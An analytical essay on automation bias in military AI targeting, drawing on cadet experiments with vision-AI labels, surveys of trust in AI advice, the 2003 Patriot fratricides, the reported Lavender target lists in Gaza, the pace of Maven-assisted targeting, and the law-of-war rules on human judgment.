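*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels on a video feed affect decisions to shoot. Australian officer cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues at a checkpoint. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a person appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, and decided each time whether to shoot. Each clip had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, and the labels resembled those from image-recognition software. The first round tested 54 cadets with clear video, and the second tested 27 others with darker, blurred video.

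| Label | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The researchers report these figures for one of two sets of clips, but the figures average out to the overall scores for both sets, 77.6% and 69.4%. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round.

These results do not show that soldiers would ignore an accurate cue. The labels were wrong as often as they were right, so they carried no information and the cadets had good reason to disregard them. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. The cadets also had time to inspect the clips carefully, whereas people in the 2026 drone study had 2.5 seconds. The second round was small enough that it could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

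The more worrying result, which has little to do with the labels, is that the cadets seem to have been inclined to shoot, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe them as hesitant. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the paper's statistical model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision in clear video if the person had a rifle, but a 32% chance if the person had an oddly shaped camera. Most cadets would therefore have shot the person with the camera. With blurred video, the chance of correctly holding fire fell to 20%.

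The claim of hesitation is based on scores of 96.1% for withholding fire and 68.9% for shooting. Those scores fit the model if they are the percentages of decisions to withhold fire and decisions to shoot that were correct. In that case, about 31% of the shots in clear video were mistakes.

The task also shows how identifying a weapon can differ from deciding to attack. The briefing explained that civilians in the area carried weapons and that cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The actors were supposed to convey that intent through their behaviour, but shooting was scored as correct if the person produced a gun and wrong otherwise. Outside the laboratory, a label that correctly identifies a rifle would not establish whether the person carrying it had hostile intent.

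Cues are more clearly useful for detection. In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Hollands describes Canadian tests of automated target detection for rifles. People detected targets much better with the system than without it, whichever way it was biased. Those who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. The detection benefit agrees with the earlier studies of soldiers by Graybeal's group and by Yeh and Wickens.

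### Experience with AI and military training

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft in a national security scenario with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey also measured their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

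Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also affected how much people used the advice.

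The survey did not assign people different levels of experience, so it can't show that experience caused the pattern. People who seek out AI may differ in other ways, such as education or confidence. The result is still a reason to doubt that a short introductory course will protect operators, because such a course may leave them with just enough knowledge to be overconfident.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Respondents first identified the target alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias and better-calibrated trust in the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

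Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public had taken the survey by mid-2023, about two years before the cadets, so the cadets had more time to learn the faults of tools such as ChatGPT. The cadets were also volunteers (45% of those invited) from a single institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The survey was online and took a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how the same cadets would behave in the tenth hour of a shift.

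### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery fired on a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the first case found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that label were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The battery tried to confirm the aircraft's identity electronically but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

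Like an "unknown" from a helmet transponder, the missing reply could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft whose equipment had failed. The crew may have taken it as confirmation of the computer's label, but it was weak evidence when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot system's performance in a 2005 report. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, roughly 4,000 for every ballistic missile threat. At that ratio, even a system that recognised every missile would have to mistake fewer than 1 in 4,000 aircraft for missiles if most of its warnings were to be correct. The board also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks.

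Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made more likely by a practice of defaulting to automated settings. Attributing them to automation bias alone would be misleading. An alert crew with one minute, no link to the wider air picture and an aircraft that appeared to be diving toward it had little basis for overruling the computer. Better data, narrower criteria and a higher threshold for firing would probably have helped more than a warning to be sceptical.

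### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli military system that searched intelligence data for suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Unnamed intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war in Gaza. A sample check had reportedly found that about 90% of its identifications were correct. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

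The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli military rules.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, say it is probably incorrect that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. No public record conclusively shows how long officers typically spent on a target.

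The 90% figure, if accurate, is a predictive value, because it describes the people the system marked. A list of 37,000 would then include about 3,700 people with no such affiliation. Being on the list did not mean that an attack followed, so the 3,700 is not a count of people killed in error. It also does not measure how many of the other 33,300 were lawful targets at the moment of a strike, or how many bystanders an attack would have killed.

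The length of the review matters less than which errors it could detect. Checking only that the target is a man would catch women marked by mistake, but not men marked by mistake because of their name, phone or relatives. By the earlier checking rule, such a check prevents little harm even if it takes only a moment. Many of the same errors could still have got through a long review if commanders had accepted a low level of confidence.

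### Why accuracy in the field is hard to know

The share of a system's marks that are right in a test may not hold where targets are rarer. Suppose software marks 90% of military trucks and 1% of civilian ones. On a road near the front where 200 of 1,000 trucks are military, it marks 180 of them and 8 civilian trucks, so 96% of its marks are right. In a town where only 10 of 1,000 trucks are military, fewer than half of its marks are right. An army advancing from the road into the town might not notice the change until it had made several mistakes.

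The enemy can also change the error rates. If it places 100 inflatable trucks beside the road and the software marks 90 of them, the share of correct marks falls from 96% to 65%. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that image-recognition models can deteriorate quickly when real scenes differ from the training images. Small changes to an image, even ones people can't see, can also mislead these models. Stickers on a stop sign, for example, can make a self-driving car misread it. An independent look by the operator is more valuable against such tricks because they may fool only the software, though a good decoy will fool both.

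A cue's reported accuracy can be misleading when some outcomes are never confirmed. Suppose a unit attacks 100 objects that software marked as military targets and later establishes what 60 of them were. If 54 of those 60 were military, the unit might report that its cue was right 90% of the time. The true figure for all 100 could be from 54% to 94%, depending on the other 40. The unconfirmed cases are unlikely to resemble the rest, because sites that are hard to assess after a strike were often hard to see before it. Targets that the software never marked leave no record unless someone finds them by other means.

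### Whether faster cues reduce mistaken attacks

People also make fatal errors by disregarding machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it. The passengers might have lived if the system had been harder to overrule.

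Automated cues can also help by speeding up targeting. An analyst who doesn't have to search for targets has more time to examine each one. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines sensor data and identifies possible targets, to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

That benefit depends on the unit using the time to check targets. The table assumes that analysts have a combined 10 hours a day, that a 30-minute review catches 80% of wrong targets and a 3-minute review catches 20%, and that neither rejects any correct ones.

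| Use of the software | Targets reviewed | Wrong targets on the list | Mistaken attacks a day | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old list, 30-minute reviews | 20 | 10% | 0.4 | 2% |
| Better list, 30-minute reviews | 20 | 5% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Better list, 3-minute reviews | 200 | 5% | 8 | 4% |

With the better list, the unit makes half as many mistaken attacks if it keeps its pace, but 20 times as many if it uses the software to attack ten times as many targets. In the third row, a person still approves every attack but stops few errors, which is what critics mean when they call human review nominal. The table does not account for the possibility that more attacks might end a war sooner.

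The pace of the American campaign against Iran in 2026 looks more like the third row, though its error rate is unknown. According to Kahn and colleagues, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. Critics warned at a September hearing in Washington that this kind of targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

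A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, intensified the debate. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer believes the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That opinion does not establish that software selected the school or that a longer review would have prevented the strike.

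There is little field evidence that AI has reduced harm to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and *The Intercept*, examined early American use of targeting AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the technology arrived, and the investigation found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase doesn't show that the software caused it, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without the software, and would need reliable records of who died in each.

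### What the rules require of human judgment

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, which addresses the problem of deception. But the directive governs weapon systems, so it largely excludes software that only compiles a list of possible targets for analysts, even if the analysts approve nearly every name.

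Other commitments deal with automation bias directly. The United States launched the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It urges states to train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft text from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons also calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" this bias. As the Vincennes case suggests, training that only encourages doubt could lead operators to reject correct cues more often.

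The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't adequately predict. It holds that AI decision-support tools should assist human judgment, not replace it, because commanders and operators remain responsible for complying with the law.

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. They must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon has told commanders in its law-of-war manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information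 indicates otherwise.

In signal detection terms, the presumption raises the cutoff for attacking. None of these texts states how high the cutoff should be, so they don't settle whether a cue that is right nine times in ten leaves too much doubt. They also don't set a minimum review time. What is feasible depends on the situation. A Patriot crew with one minute to respond to an apparent missile can verify far less than an analyst compiling a target list days before a strike, so a 20-second review would be much harder to justify for the analyst.
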